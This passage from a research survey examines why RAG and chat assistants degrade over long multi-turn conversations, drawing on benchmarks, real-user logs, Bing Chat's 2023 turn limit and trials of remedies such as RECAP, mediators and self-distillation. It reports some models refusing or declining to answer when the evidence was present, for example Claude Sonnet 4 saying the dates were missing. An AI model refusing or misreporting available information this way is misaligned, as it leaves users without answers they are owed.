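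*UNREAL* (2026) comes closer to the conditions of a RAG history. It always gives the model the right passage, then adds either random passages or ones a retriever picked for the question. The retrieved passages did more harm than the same number of random ones, and the difference grew as more were added. This fits the earlier MTRAG result, in which extra search results made GPT-4o's answers worse even with only five passages in total. Clutter can therefore lower scores even when the context is short enough that length alone should hardly affect a large model.

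A passage left over from turn 3 probably falls between the two kinds. It matches the question from turn 3, and it will resemble the evidence for turn 8 only if the user has stayed on the same subject. Neither study tests such passages, so any estimate of their effect is a guess.

Outdated evidence is a different problem because the old passage answers the question, but incorrectly. Suppose turn 2 retrieved last year's leave policy and turn 6 retrieves this year's. The model has to detect the conflict and use the newer policy, which may be hard if the passages are undated. Retrieval order doesn't show which policy is newer, since a search can easily return the older one second.

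There is little direct evidence on this. Chroma analysed the wrong answers in its writing test for only one combination of texts. The two sentences that appeared most often in those answers were the classmate's worst advice and the advice from high school, not the advice that the user had stopped believing in. However, that sentence includes the words "but not anymore", while an outdated web page usually looks like a current one.

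*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* includes planted sentences that contradict general knowledge. These test whether a model follows the text over its training, but not whether it uses newer text over older. Ai2's *StateBench* (2026) comes closer to testing this by measuring how well models track information that changes over a long document, at four levels of difficulty. However, the order of a document shows which statement came last, and two search results often have no such order.

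### Finding one reply among many

Some long-context tests use a conversation as the text. In multi-round coreference resolution (MRCR), the model receives a long artificial conversation in which the user asks for many pieces of writing, including several identical requests. It must then reproduce one particular reply. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs". In the eight-needle version, eight replies fit the description, so the model has to keep track of their order.

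This is a hard test of clutter because the wrong replies are nearly identical in kind to the right one. The model doesn't have to search a document collection, and its own mistakes can't build up because the history is fixed.

Scores on the eight-needle version rose very quickly during 2026. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) collected the results available in March. The vendor CodingFleet later added two more models in a blog post, and the programmer Simon Willison reported GPT-6 Astra's scores in September:

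| Model | Length in tokens | Score (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5 | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6 | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76 | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | up to 1 million | 32.2 | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.5 | 512,000 to 1 million | 74.0 | CodingFleet |
| GPT-6 Astra | 256,000 to 512,000 | 100 | Willison |
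| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3 | Willison |

In *HELM Long Context*, Mai and Attia (September 2025) chose a set of tests for Stanford's long-context leaderboard that included MRCR. Most of the tests were still difficult for recent models. They also complained that rigorous, comparable results for recent models were scarce, which is still a fair objection to a table assembled from several sources.

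Progress hasn't been steady. Claude Opus 4.7's score was less than half its predecessor's. CodingFleet attributes the drop to a deliberate trade-off in favour of honesty. If that is right, the newer model may have declined to answer more often, as earlier Claude models did in Chroma's tests.

GPT-6 Astra's MRCR results leave little reason to think that the best models still lose track of a reply simply because the conversation is long. At turn 8, even the system that keeps its passages has only about 22,000 tokens of input, roughly a fiftieth of the longest inputs in MRCR. But the test requires only an exact copy of something the user has described precisely, so a near-perfect score doesn't show that a model can connect a museum to a city, reject an outdated policy or stay within what its passages support.

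Earlier models' weak scores don't apply to short conversations either. A model that scores 24.5% at a million tokens may do very well at 22,000. If a system discards its old passages and its score drops sharply on a benchmark of eight turns or fewer, length alone probably doesn't explain the drop, particularly for a large model.

### Remembering past conversations

Memory benchmarks test whether an assistant can use what the user told it days or months earlier. The assistant searches past dialogue instead of a document collection, and the correct answer depends on what the user said. A good score would show that an assistant remembers the employee's move to Germany, but not that it can then find the German leave policy.

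*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoCoMo, a benchmark of conversations with about 300 turns spread over up to 35 sessions. The conversations average only about 9,000 tokens because people chatting write short messages and don't paste in documents. In the token count above, a RAG system that keeps its retrieved passages exceeds 9,000 tokens at turn 4. The number of turns in a benchmark is therefore a poor measure of how much text the model must process.

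LongMemEval, by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), contains far more text. Its questions are about a user's past chats with an assistant, and some need facts from several sessions, a calculation with dates, or the latest version of a fact that has changed. Chroma used 306 of these questions after removing 38 that were ambiguous or unanswerable. Each model answered them once with the full chat history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens.

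Every model scored higher with the short version of the history than with the long one. Letting models reason before answering improved both scores, but the short version still scored higher. In one case, the user asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and planting some tomato saplings. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates, although it did. The Claude models' scores fell more on the long version than any other family's, and such refusals account for much of that drop.

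Without the extra reasoning, the models generally did best on questions about facts that had changed, with either version of the history. This is mildly reassuring about outdated information, at least when the user states the change and the order of the chats shows which statement is newer. But these questions may simply be easier than those that involve working with dates, so long histories could still reduce accuracy on them.

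A 113,000-token history corresponds to about turn 40 in a system that keeps five passages per turn, and about turn 410 in one that discards them. The full history in the comparison is also longer, puts the evidence farther from the question and contains similar material from other chats. The comparison therefore measures the total effect of a cluttered history, but not how much each of these differences contributes.

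Chroma built its short prompts from the benchmark's own labels and manual corrections, so they represent a search that never misses anything. A real search might find the mention of the workshop but miss the mention of the tomatoes, and the model would then have done better with the whole history. The results therefore don't show that an assistant should always search its history instead of reading all of it.

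On the LoCoMo benchmark, Maharana and colleagues found that search worked particularly well when a model had first turned the dialogue into short factual statements about each speaker. Searching summaries of whole sessions helped much less, even when the search found the right summary, probably because the summary had left out the needed detail. These results come from GPT-3.5-generation models, which had more trouble with long inputs than current models do.

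*UNREAL* more recently compared giving a model selected passages with giving it the full text, using LOFT, a set of long-context tasks built largely from document collections. The model did better with selected passages, regardless of how many were selected. Documents are easier to search than dialogue in one respect, because a passage usually names its subject, while a chat message such as "let's do the second one" can't be understood without the messages around it.

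The errors that Xiao and colleagues planted faded from rewritten summaries but not from stored exchanges. Summaries presumably lose true details in the same way, including some the user may need later in the conversation.

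## Evidence from deployed systems and real users

Very little evidence from real use measures retrieval turn by turn. Most public chat logs come from assistants that didn't search for documents, and nobody has checked most of the answers in them. The logs do show how long people talk to an assistant, how they spread their requests across turns and how often they correct it.

### How long conversations run

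Most conversations are short. *WildChat* (2024) describes about a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. The conversations averaged 2.52 turns. About 41% had more than one turn, and 3.7% had more than ten. Another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, averages two turns, according to *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024).

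These averages understate the importance of later turns. Each conversation has one first turn, so at 2.52 turns per conversation, about 40% of turns are first turns and the other 60% follow earlier ones. A single-turn test therefore resembles most WildChat conversations but only a minority of turns.

Regular users have longer conversations. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected 138,000 conversations from people who each had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. The collection contains 825,000 turns, or about six per conversation, so about five in six turns come after the first. WildChat users who met the same criteria averaged only about 2.6 turns per conversation. Nearly 95% of the people in a later version of WildChat had just one conversation, so many were probably trying out a free service.

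Conversations with search assistants may be shorter still. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where people question two anonymous search assistants side by side. Of 24,069 conversations from the spring of 2025, 22.4% had more than one turn and about 3% had five or more. But people visit this site to compare models, and some may leave once they have picked a winner.

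A conversation with many turns may also contain several unrelated tasks, and the earlier turns are clutter once the user has changed the subject. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 cases in which people asked an assistant for buying advice. The user sent at least two messages in 23 of them, but a later message concerned the same purchase in only 18 of those.

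### Details that arrive late or never

The SHARDED experiments assume that people reveal a request in pieces. In *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, Tannenbaum (2026) looked for this in 670 commercial conversations and 7,463 from PRISM, a research project in which people from many countries talked to various models. Tannenbaum used simple rules to search the users' messages for nine kinds of content, such as a budget, a location or a request for a comparison. In 50.3% of the commercial conversations and 44.8% of the PRISM ones, the last message lacked at least one kind of content that had appeared earlier. For example, a user might give a budget at turn 2 and end with "Which one would you pick?"

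Such omissions were more common in longer conversations. In the commercial set, they occurred in 36.5% of conversations with two user messages and 72.2% of those with five or more. However, the rules count corrections as content, and a user who corrected the assistant at turn 2 doesn't need to repeat the correction at turn 5. The figures therefore overstate how often the last message omits something the system needs. Tannenbaum, who works at an AI-search company, didn't measure whether the omissions made answers worse.

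People add requirements during a conversation, but more slowly than SHARDED's users. In the commercial conversations, 19.4% of follow-up messages introduced a new kind of content, whereas every message in SHARDED adds a clue.

Some requests lack a necessary detail from the start. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, had a language model classify 600 queries from OpenAssistant, a collection of chats written by volunteers. It rated more than 23% as severely underspecified. One user wanted parking "near 72nd St" without naming the city, so a search could easily return places in the wrong one. The sample excluded queries of one or two words, like "its address?", so the true share may be higher. GPT-4 usually answered underspecified queries directly instead of asking for the missing detail.

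### Search assistants in live use

Search Arena comes closest to the evidence needed here because it records real users' conversations with live web search systems, along with the pages each system retrieved. Users compared two assistants and could vote for the better one at any point in a conversation, and they cast 12,652 votes. But the main results pool all turns, so they don't show whether answers or citations got worse as conversations went on.

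These votes are also a poor measure of decline. If both assistants get worse at turn 5, each may still win as often as before. Users could also vote that both answers were bad, and the share of such votes at each turn would be more informative. That share would still measure opinion more than accuracy. When three experts judged 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

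Users' votes are an especially unreliable measure of grounding. Miroyan and colleagues had a language model check the citations in about 800 conversations, then estimated how strongly each kind of citation was associated with winning a vote. The association was about as strong for irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) as for citations that supported the claim (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. An assistant whose citations got steadily less relevant over a conversation might therefore lose few votes.

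*Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), which is about how often AI answers cite a given website, distinguishes the citation rate in first answers, the citation rate per turn and the chance of at least one citation in a conversation. Errors can be measured in the same three ways. If a company reported only the share of conversations with an error, long conversations would do worse even at a constant error rate per turn, because they have more turns.

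### Legal, customer-service and medical assistants

*HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) studied a RAG chatbot for Indian consumer law. Legal experts held 115 conversations with it, averaging 7.39 turns and 4.04 detected hallucinations, or roughly one for every two turns. The experts deliberately probed difficult points, so customers might see fewer errors. The averages don't show whether the errors came early or late in a conversation.

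Their automatic detector wrongly flagged an email address as a hallucination in a legal notice drafted by the chatbot. The address came from earlier in the conversation, but the detector flagged it because it wasn't in the legal documents. Such false alarms are likely to become more common as the user supplies more details, and the same kind of mistake may also lower MTRAG's later grounding scores.

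*SAGE* (2026) reports customer service scores by turn, but they come from a benchmark. In most scenarios, performance peaked around turn 5 and was lower by turn 15. The decline was sometimes small. For example, the score for following the correct procedure in the property-service scenario fell from 58.6 to 55.5.

ThReadMed-QA tested models on questions that real patients had asked physicians, so the patients never saw the models' replies. Munnangi and Savage scored the models on each question in a thread. Claude Haiku scored 72.3 out of 100 on the first question and 25 points lower on the third. All 238 threads had at least three questions, so patients leaving early can't explain this drop. After the third question, the number of threads fell to 109, then 61, then 40, so later scores come from an increasingly unusual group of patients.

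### Bing Chat's turn limit

In February 2023, Microsoft limited the length of conversations with Bing Chat, a search assistant it had just released to a limited group of testers. Bing Chat combined web search with OpenAI's GPT-4. On 15 February, after the first week of testing, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that 71% of testers had given its answers a thumbs up. But in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into unhelpful replies in the wrong tone. Microsoft suspected that very long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

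Two days later, Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 turns a day. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic with an empty history. The company said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

Many testers asked for longer conversations, and the following week Microsoft raised the limit to six turns. It attributed the original cap to "a handful of cases" and said that internal testing would not typically find such long sessions. Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* reported that the limit was 30 turns by 1 June. Microsoft had been changing the product daily, so any problem at five turns was evidently not a permanent limit of the technology.

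Microsoft's statements about this episode mostly concern repetition and tone, and contain no error rates by turn. They don't show that search assistants become inaccurate in long conversations, although people sometimes cite the episode as proof of this. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), published in April, calls the problem of repetition and tone "conversational drift". It discusses unsupported answers separately and links them to topics such as calculations, financial data and exact dates. Fortune (2023) reported that users had also complained of errors about the current year and in financial calculations, which can happen at the first turn.

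The April document also counts a statement as grounded if the search results or the recent conversation support it. An error repeated from earlier in the conversation could therefore count as grounded, as it could under MTRAG's definition.

### Why long conversations differ from short ones

Conversation logs could be misleading even if every turn were scored for accuracy without error, because users decide when to stop. A user may continue because the first answer was bad, or because it was good and made them curious. Short conversations are also ambiguous. *Multi-Turn Agentic Scientific Literature Search via Workflow Induction* (2026) counted how many turns six volunteers needed to find satisfactory papers, and warns that a low number may mean they gave up.

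Suppose a log contains 1,000 conversations, half on easy topics and half on hard ones. At every turn, the system answers 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones correctly. After each turn, 20% of users with easy topics continue, while 60% of those with hard topics continue because they still need help. At turn 2, 100 easy conversations and 300 hard ones remain, and average accuracy falls from 70% to 60%. At turn 3, 20 easy and 180 hard ones remain, and accuracy is 54%. Average accuracy in the log has fallen 16 points, although the system's accuracy on each type of topic has not changed.

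The bias can also run the other way. If 60% of users with easy topics continue and only 20% of those with hard ones, accuracy in the log rises to 86%. This could hide a real decline, as the last column shows:

| Turn | Conversations left | Accuracy if hard topics continue | Accuracy if easy topics continue | Same, but the system loses 10 points per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
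| 2 | 400 | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| 3 | 200 | 54% | 86% | 66% |

In the last column, every user's chance of a correct answer falls 20 points by turn 3, but the log shows a drop of only four points.

One way to reduce this bias is to follow only the conversations that reach turn 3 and compare their first, second and third turns. In the example, accuracy would then stay at 54% in the first case and fall from 86% to 76% to 66% in the last. ThReadMed-QA's first three questions allow this comparison. But some bias remains if a bad answer prompts the next message, because the conversations that reach turn 3 would then contain too many failures at turns 1 and 2, making the third turn look better by comparison.

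Later questions may also be harder. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) compares people's ratings of model-written and human-written replies over the course of a dialogue. Ratings of the human replies rose slightly while those of the model's replies fell, so the later turns can't simply have been harder to answer well. These were role-play dialogues, though, and a reply can get a worse rating without being less accurate.

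A company could test whether earlier turns make answers less reliable by clearing the history at turn 5 for randomly chosen users, or by answering the same message with and without the earlier turns, and having people check the answers. Microsoft's changes to Bing's turn limits could also have provided evidence, but its posts give no accuracy figures from before and after each change.

### How users repair errors

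If an assistant names Steve Jobs as Apple's current CEO, a simulated user with a fixed script will still ask where he was born. Many real users would notice the error and correct it.

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied logs from WildChat and Bing Chat. ("Grounding" here means mutual understanding between speakers, not support from documents.) On average across the two, users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their messages and restated a request in another 5%. In a dataset where a person played the assistant, the figures were 3% and 4%, though those conversations were about different tasks. GPT-4o-mini labelled the messages, and its labels matched human ones only moderately well.

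Users can also start a new session, which removes the old mistakes from the history. Among people with several WildChat sessions, 10.7% of sessions began with a corrected or reworded version of a request from the previous half hour. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) also found WildChat users abandoning a conversation for a new one, and quotes an online complaint that an assistant gives only "3–5 responses before you need to start over".

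In WildChat, 12% of user messages corrected or restated something, but the rate was 30% after a message that had already done so. The first correction may have failed, or some conversations may involve harder requests. If users had a 30% chance of making a correction in 40% of conversations, whether or not they had just made one, and never made one in the rest, the rates would also be 12% and 30%.

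Users can repair only the errors they notice. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to classify 100,000 WildChat conversations and found a failure in 63% of them. In 79% of those failed conversations, the user showed no sign of noticing. The 79% is inflated because most of the conversations had only one user message, so the user had no chance to react. Among failed conversations with several turns, the share was 50%.

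Even the 50% is hard to interpret, since a complaint can turn a one-turn conversation into a longer one. Claude also worked from labels that three models had assigned to each conversation, rather than from a check of the facts. Newer models did much better when Potts and Sudhof gave them 2,000 of the single-turn requests, failing less than 10% of the time. Most of these failures also counted as unnoticed, but this means little because no user saw the replies.

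Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where a user can often run the code and see that it doesn't work. Someone asking a search assistant about an unfamiliar subject can check the answer only by opening the sources, and the Search Arena votes suggest that few people do this carefully. User repair may therefore help least with unsupported claims, which retrieval is supposed to prevent.

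A system that sends only the latest message to the retriever may fail when the user corrects it, because a message like "No, the other one" is a poor query. The wrong answer also stays in the history unless the user starts again.

Per-turn accuracy understates how often users end up with the right answer when their corrections succeed. If a system gives a wrong answer, the user corrects it and the system then gives the right one, its accuracy is 50%, but the user still leaves with the right answer.

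## Trials of remedies

Users miss many errors, so researchers have also looked for ways to make the systems recover without users' help. Their trials also test what causes the decline. If a model regains its single-turn score once someone restates the request, the form of the conversation caused the decline rather than a lack of ability. This inference is weaker when a remedy changes several things at once, as most do. Most of the trials also involved no document search, so it is uncertain whether the remedies would help a RAG system.

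### Restating the request

Laban and colleagues devised two simple remedies, RECAP and SNOWBALL. In RECAP, a SHARDED conversation finishes as usual, then one more user message lists every clue and the model answers again. In SNOWBALL, each new message repeats all the earlier clues. In the problem about Jay's snowballs, the user would again ask how long Jay needs and mention the snowball fight before adding that he can make 20 an hour. Handa and Azad report that, without retrieval, both remedies recovered part of the loss but did not restore the single-turn score.

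Handa and Azad then tried both with retrieval, using three models and all seven retrievers. With only the latest message as the query, RECAP recovered 92–123% of the gap between FULL and SHARDED for HippoRAG, LightRAG and ToG-2, but only 7–39% for BM25, the dense retriever, RAPTOR and HippoRAG2.

HippoRAG, LightRAG and ToG-2 use a language model to pick out names or keywords before they search, so a list of clues works about as well for them as the original question. The other four search with the wording itself or a vector made from it, so a chatty list is a poor query for them even when nothing is missing. After the recap, HippoRAG found at least as much evidence as it did with the original question, while BM25 found less than it had in the last search of the SHARDED conversation.

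RECAP changes both the search query and the text the model reads, so either could explain the recovery. But the retrievers divided in the same way when the query contained all the user's messages. In that case, the last search already included every clue, so the recap could only repeat them. This suggests that models also benefit from reading the whole request in one place.

RECAP gives the model an extra attempt, which can only help because the scoring counts the best answer. SNOWBALL adds no turn but recovered 94–117% of the gap for the three retrievers that extract names or keywords. It recovered 38–49% for the dense retriever, RAPTOR and HippoRAG2, and made BM25 worse. Recoveries above 100% probably mean little, because FULL allows only one attempt and some of the gaps were small. LightRAG's gap, for example, averaged 4.1 points over all ten models, so 10% of it is less than half a point.

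Both remedies leave the model's earlier wrong replies in the history. If those replies had done lasting damage, restating the request should not have restored the score so completely. At least for these questions, the model could evidently answer correctly despite its earlier mistakes once it had a clear request and suitable passages.

An assistant could apply SNOWBALL automatically by adding the user's earlier messages to each new one, whereas RECAP requires knowing which turn is the last. But SNOWBALL suits conversations about a single question. When the user moves between questions, it would keep repeating the old ones, much like the joined queries that made retrieval worse on MTRAG.

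### Planning the search

Handa and Azad also tested Plan-on-Graph, in which a language model directs the search. The model divides the question into smaller goals and explores a graph of facts one link at a time, choosing which links to follow and recording what it finds. After each step it judges whether it has enough evidence. If not, it can go back or start from another point, up to a limit of four links.

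When the query contained all the user's messages, F1 fell by 2.0 points from FULL to SHARDED. With only the latest message, the planner couldn't break the whole question into goals, and F1 fell by 10.0 points, or 30%, the largest relative loss of any retriever.

The small loss doesn't prove that planning helps. Plan-on-Graph scored 33.4 in FULL, about the same as BM25 and LightRAG, the two weakest retrievers. LightRAG lost only 2.1 points without planning, so a low starting score or a search based on extracted names might explain the result equally well. Plan-on-Graph also needed far more model calls than ToG-2, averaging 47.5 per conversation for retrieval alone, compared with 6.9. It was designed for ready-made knowledge graphs, but Handa and Azad ran it on a graph that a language model had extracted from the passages, which may have lowered its score.

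The stronger search agents that Tack and colleagues tested are a better guide to current systems. GPT 5.5 did much worse when the user revealed the details gradually, even with many searches per turn, though GPT 5.1 did not. More searching evidently doesn't remove the problem for every model.

### Rewriting the conversation as one request

Liu and colleagues put a second model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator reads the conversation and writes a single complete request, which the assistant answers. To guide the mediator, another model compares failed conversations with the full versions of the same tasks and turns the differences into a short list of rules. This step needed only five examples of each kind of task.

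The average scores cover programming, database queries, tool calls and arithmetic:

| Average score | Whole request (FULL) | One clue per turn (SHARDED) | SHARDED with mediator | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

The gains were largest on tool calls, at 40 to 46 points. Database queries remained difficult. GPT-5.2 scored 64.5 on them with the mediator, compared with 96.3 in FULL.

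Liu and colleagues take the recovery as evidence that the assistants had misunderstood what the user wanted. But the mediator also removes the assistant's replies from its input, and one of the generated rules is to ignore them. Discarding bad replies could therefore explain some of the gain, though probably only a minor part. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, which used different models, replacing earlier replies with "Acknowledged" raised scores by only 2.7 points. Combining the scattered messages into one request seems to matter more.

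An ordinary summary of the conversation had less effect, raising GPT-4o-mini's average only from 53.6 to 54.7. Its score improved on programming but fell from 52.5 to 44.9 on database queries. A summary can include what each side said without making clear what the assistant should now do.

The mediator requires an extra model call each time it rewrites a request. Giving it whole example conversations instead of the rules produced similar accuracy but used 3.6 times as many tokens. The rules may work better on the benchmark than with real people, because the same simulated user produced both the examples and the test conversations.

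If a RAG system also used the mediator's request as the search query, one mistake in the request would spoil both the search and the answer. Meng and Ilvovsky got better answers when they gave the model the original message alongside the rewrite, which is a reason not to discard the conversation entirely.

### Teaching a model to wait

Models that answered late in a SHARDED conversation tended to do better, so an obvious remedy is to make them wait. *Found in Conversation* first tried this without training, by instructing models not to answer until the user had supplied every necessary value. On arithmetic problems, this raised Phi-4's accuracy from 61.2% to 67.9% but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 44.7% to 31.3%. Having GPT-4o-mini decide at each turn whether there was enough information made all five models worse. When Llama made that decision itself, its accuracy fell to 4.4%, presumably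 because it rarely decided that it had enough.

Training worked much better. The researchers first trained each model on conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for missing details and answers correctly once it has them all. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 44.7% to 55.6%.

In a second stage, called self-distillation, the model learns from its own single-turn behaviour. One copy, the teacher, receives all the clues in one message, while the student receives them over several turns. At each position $t$ in the final answer, the teacher assigns probabilities $p_t$ to the possible next tokens and the student assigns $q_t$. Training reduces the average distance between them over the $n$ tokens of the answer,

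$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(p_t \parallel m_t) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(q_t \parallel m_t)\right], \qquad m_t = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_t+q_t).$$

The distance is zero when the student model answers exactly as it would have if the user had provided everything at once. Llama's accuracy rose to 71.7%, about the same as its original 71.5% in CONCAT. Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the two stages together closed 75–100% of the gap between CONCAT and SHARDED. Waiting helps, but most of Llama's recovery came from learning to answer well after a fragmented conversation.

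Some of the recovery came from Llama answering more often, rather than from being misled less by earlier turns. Before training, Llama gave no answer in 22.2% of conversations, even after the user had revealed every clue. Training cut this to 3.3%. If the additional answers were right about as often as the others, they would account for roughly half of Llama's 27-point gain.

The trained models mostly used fewer tokens per conversation, up to 33% fewer, because they stopped writing long premature solutions. Adapting them to database queries or tool calls took 45 to 201 more examples and at most six hours on one A100 graphics processor. However, the smallest model's accuracy in CONCAT fell from 60.2% to 52.6%.

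Training models to ask questions has had mixed results. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* compares two such methods. RLAAR, which rewards a model for holding back when information is missing, raised the ratio of multi-turn to single-turn scores from 0.55 to 0.76 for Qwen2.5-7B. CollabLLM, which trains a model to request information, barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's arithmetic score, which was 43.3% with the training and 44.3% without it. But the simulated user in these tests reveals one clue per turn whether or not the model asks, so asking would help more with a real user who never volunteers the missing detail.

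Waiting to answer could even do harm in a RAG system that discards the passages it retrieves. In the Real Housewives conversation, a model trained to respond only by asking for details would never have written down the date it needed later. It would do better to delay its final answer but write down the relevant facts it has found.

### Other ways to learn from single-turn answers

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* introduces a training method that uses rewards instead of a teacher's token probabilities. The model writes several final answers to the same conversation, and each earns a reward $R = R_v + \alpha R_s$. Here $R_v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is a small weight. The other term is the single-turn anchor,

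$$R_s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(m_t \mid q, m_{<t})\right)^{1/n},$$

where $\pi$ is the original model, $q$ is the whole question in one message and $m_t$ is token $t$ of the answer. The anchor is high when the original model would have been likely to write the same answer to the whole question.

Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on arithmetic problems split over several turns from 63.8% to 85.7%. Rewarding correct answers without the anchor raised it to 80.3%, so the anchor contributed about a quarter of the gain. When the user started with false details and corrected them later, the anchor didn't help this model, which scored 82.2% with the anchor and 83.6% without it.

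The change in the model's behaviour after training is better evidence about the cause than its higher score. Before training, its final answers closely resembled its previous reply whether the conversation had gone well or badly. Afterwards, they still did in good conversations but less so in bad ones, as judged by GPT-4o. The model had apparently become more selective about reusing its earlier work.

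The researchers trained the models only on arithmetic but also tested them on summarizing long documents, the task closest to RAG. Scores for multi-turn summaries rose by a modest 5 to 8 points for three models and fell slightly for Qwen2.5-7B.

In *MAIGO*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use self-distillation to stop a model's mistakes from affecting its later replies. In the middle of a conversation, the teacher sees the user's messages but none of the model's replies. The student still has its own replies in its history, but learns to respond as if it had made no earlier mistakes. For the final answer, the teacher also receives the whole request. Qwen2.5-7B's average SHARDED accuracy rose from 52.8% to 66.1%, closing about half of the gap to its FULL score. Training used about 6,400 examples for each of the four kinds of task, and FULL scores changed by no more than 2.3 points. The gain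 combines the effects of both kinds of teaching, so it doesn't show how much came from hiding the replies from the teacher.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* describes Intent-OPSD, whose teacher sees only the requirements still in force. If the user suggests buying two bags instead of four and then rejects the idea, the teacher's version of the task simply mentions four. The student has to reach the same answer from the full conversation. The researchers compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, averaging over four models and four kinds of task:

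| Accuracy (%) | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Intent-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change suggested | 46.1 | 55.6 | 59.4 |
| Clarification only | 42.7 | 51.8 | 55.6 |
| Change suggested and accepted | 41.0 | 43.0 | 50.9 |
| Change suggested and rejected | 31.5 | 39.1 | 38.6 |
| Average | 40.3 | 47.4 | 51.1 |

Intent-OPSD clearly helps, but it seems mainly to teach models to handle requests that are split into parts, rather than to reduce the confusion it was designed to address. Before training, a rejected suggestion lowered accuracy by 14.6 points compared with no suggestion. After training, it lowered accuracy by 20.9 points, because the models had improved more on conversations without suggestions. The benefit also depends on the task, with an average gain of 21 points on tool calls but only about 2 on programming. On arithmetic with rejected suggestions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy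 fell from 37.9% to 23.3%.

All these training methods assume that the single-turn and multi-turn versions contain the same information. Retrieval would break that assumption, since the whole question and a list of fragments can retrieve different passages. A student trained to copy its teacher might then learn to state facts that appear only in the teacher's passages. Its answers could become more accurate but less grounded in the passages it was given. Giving the student and teacher the same passages would avoid this but leave the search untrained.

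### Finding the mistake or starting again

Restarting discards what the system got right along with its mistakes. In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) try to find and remove only the mistake. Suppose a user wants a flight that leaves "not before 6 p.m.", but the assistant records the opposite and keeps only earlier flights. The user rejects its suggestion several turns later, which shows that something went wrong but not where.

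Their method, LOCI, lists every request the user might have had in mind and estimates how likely each one is, given the recorded requirements and the rejection. For recorded requirement $i$, the probability that it wrongly excluded the user's real request is

$$c_i = \sum_x b(x)\,[1-\ell_i(x)],$$

where $b(x)$ is the estimated probability of request $x$, and $\ell_i(x)$ is 1 if $x$ satisfies the requirement and 0 if it does not. LOCI removes a requirement when $c_i$ is high, checks it with the user when $c_i$ is moderate, and keeps it when $c_i$ is low.

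The researchers tested LOCI on Twenty Questions, a game in which the assistant identifies a hidden item by asking yes-or-no questions. Llama 3.1 8B played both sides and made its own mistakes. After a wrong guess, LOCI needed an average of 8.1 more exchanges to reach the right answer, compared with 20.2 for checking the recorded requirements from newest to oldest and 41.8 for restarting. Across the four categories of items, LOCI needed 46–79% fewer exchanges than the best alternative. It also did better than asking Llama to find its own mistake, which suggests that a model that has misread an answer is bad at locating its own error.

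Restarting came much closer to LOCI's performance on MultiWOZ, a dataset of conversations about bookings and similar tasks. Restarting took 3.2 additional exchanges and LOCI took 2.6, because the assistant could quickly ask again for a price range or an area. The value of careful repair therefore depends on how hard the lost information is to recover.

LOCI works only if someone can list the possible requests and the user notices the wrong answer. For questions about leave, a company could list the combinations of country and contract type, but few assistants handle such a limited range of requests. LOCI also would not catch a false claim about a document, because that error is not a misreading of the user. Checking earlier claims with a new search might catch it, but Morosini and colleagues did not test document retrieval.

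A user can also start a new chat and restate everything in one message, which amounts to the CONCAT condition. In Laban and colleagues' tests without retrieval, restating everything nearly restored the single-turn score. In Handa and Azad's tests with retrieval, it helped HippoRAG but hurt BM25. Resetting a RAG conversation therefore helps only if the new message is also a good search query.

### Gains and costs compared

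The gains below come from different models and tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the remedies. The last column shows which results come from tests with document retrieval.

| Remedy | Failure addressed | Gain | Main cost or condition | Tried with retrieval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP | Request split over turns | 92–123% of the loss with name or keyword extraction, 7–39% without | One more turn, and knowing when to add it | Yes |
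| SNOWBALL | Request split over turns | 94–117% of the loss with extraction, 38–49% without; BM25 got worse | Longer message at every turn | Yes |
| Plan-on-Graph | Missing evidence | Loss of only 2.0 points with all messages, but 10.0 with the latest | 47.5 model calls per conversation, low accuracy | Yes |
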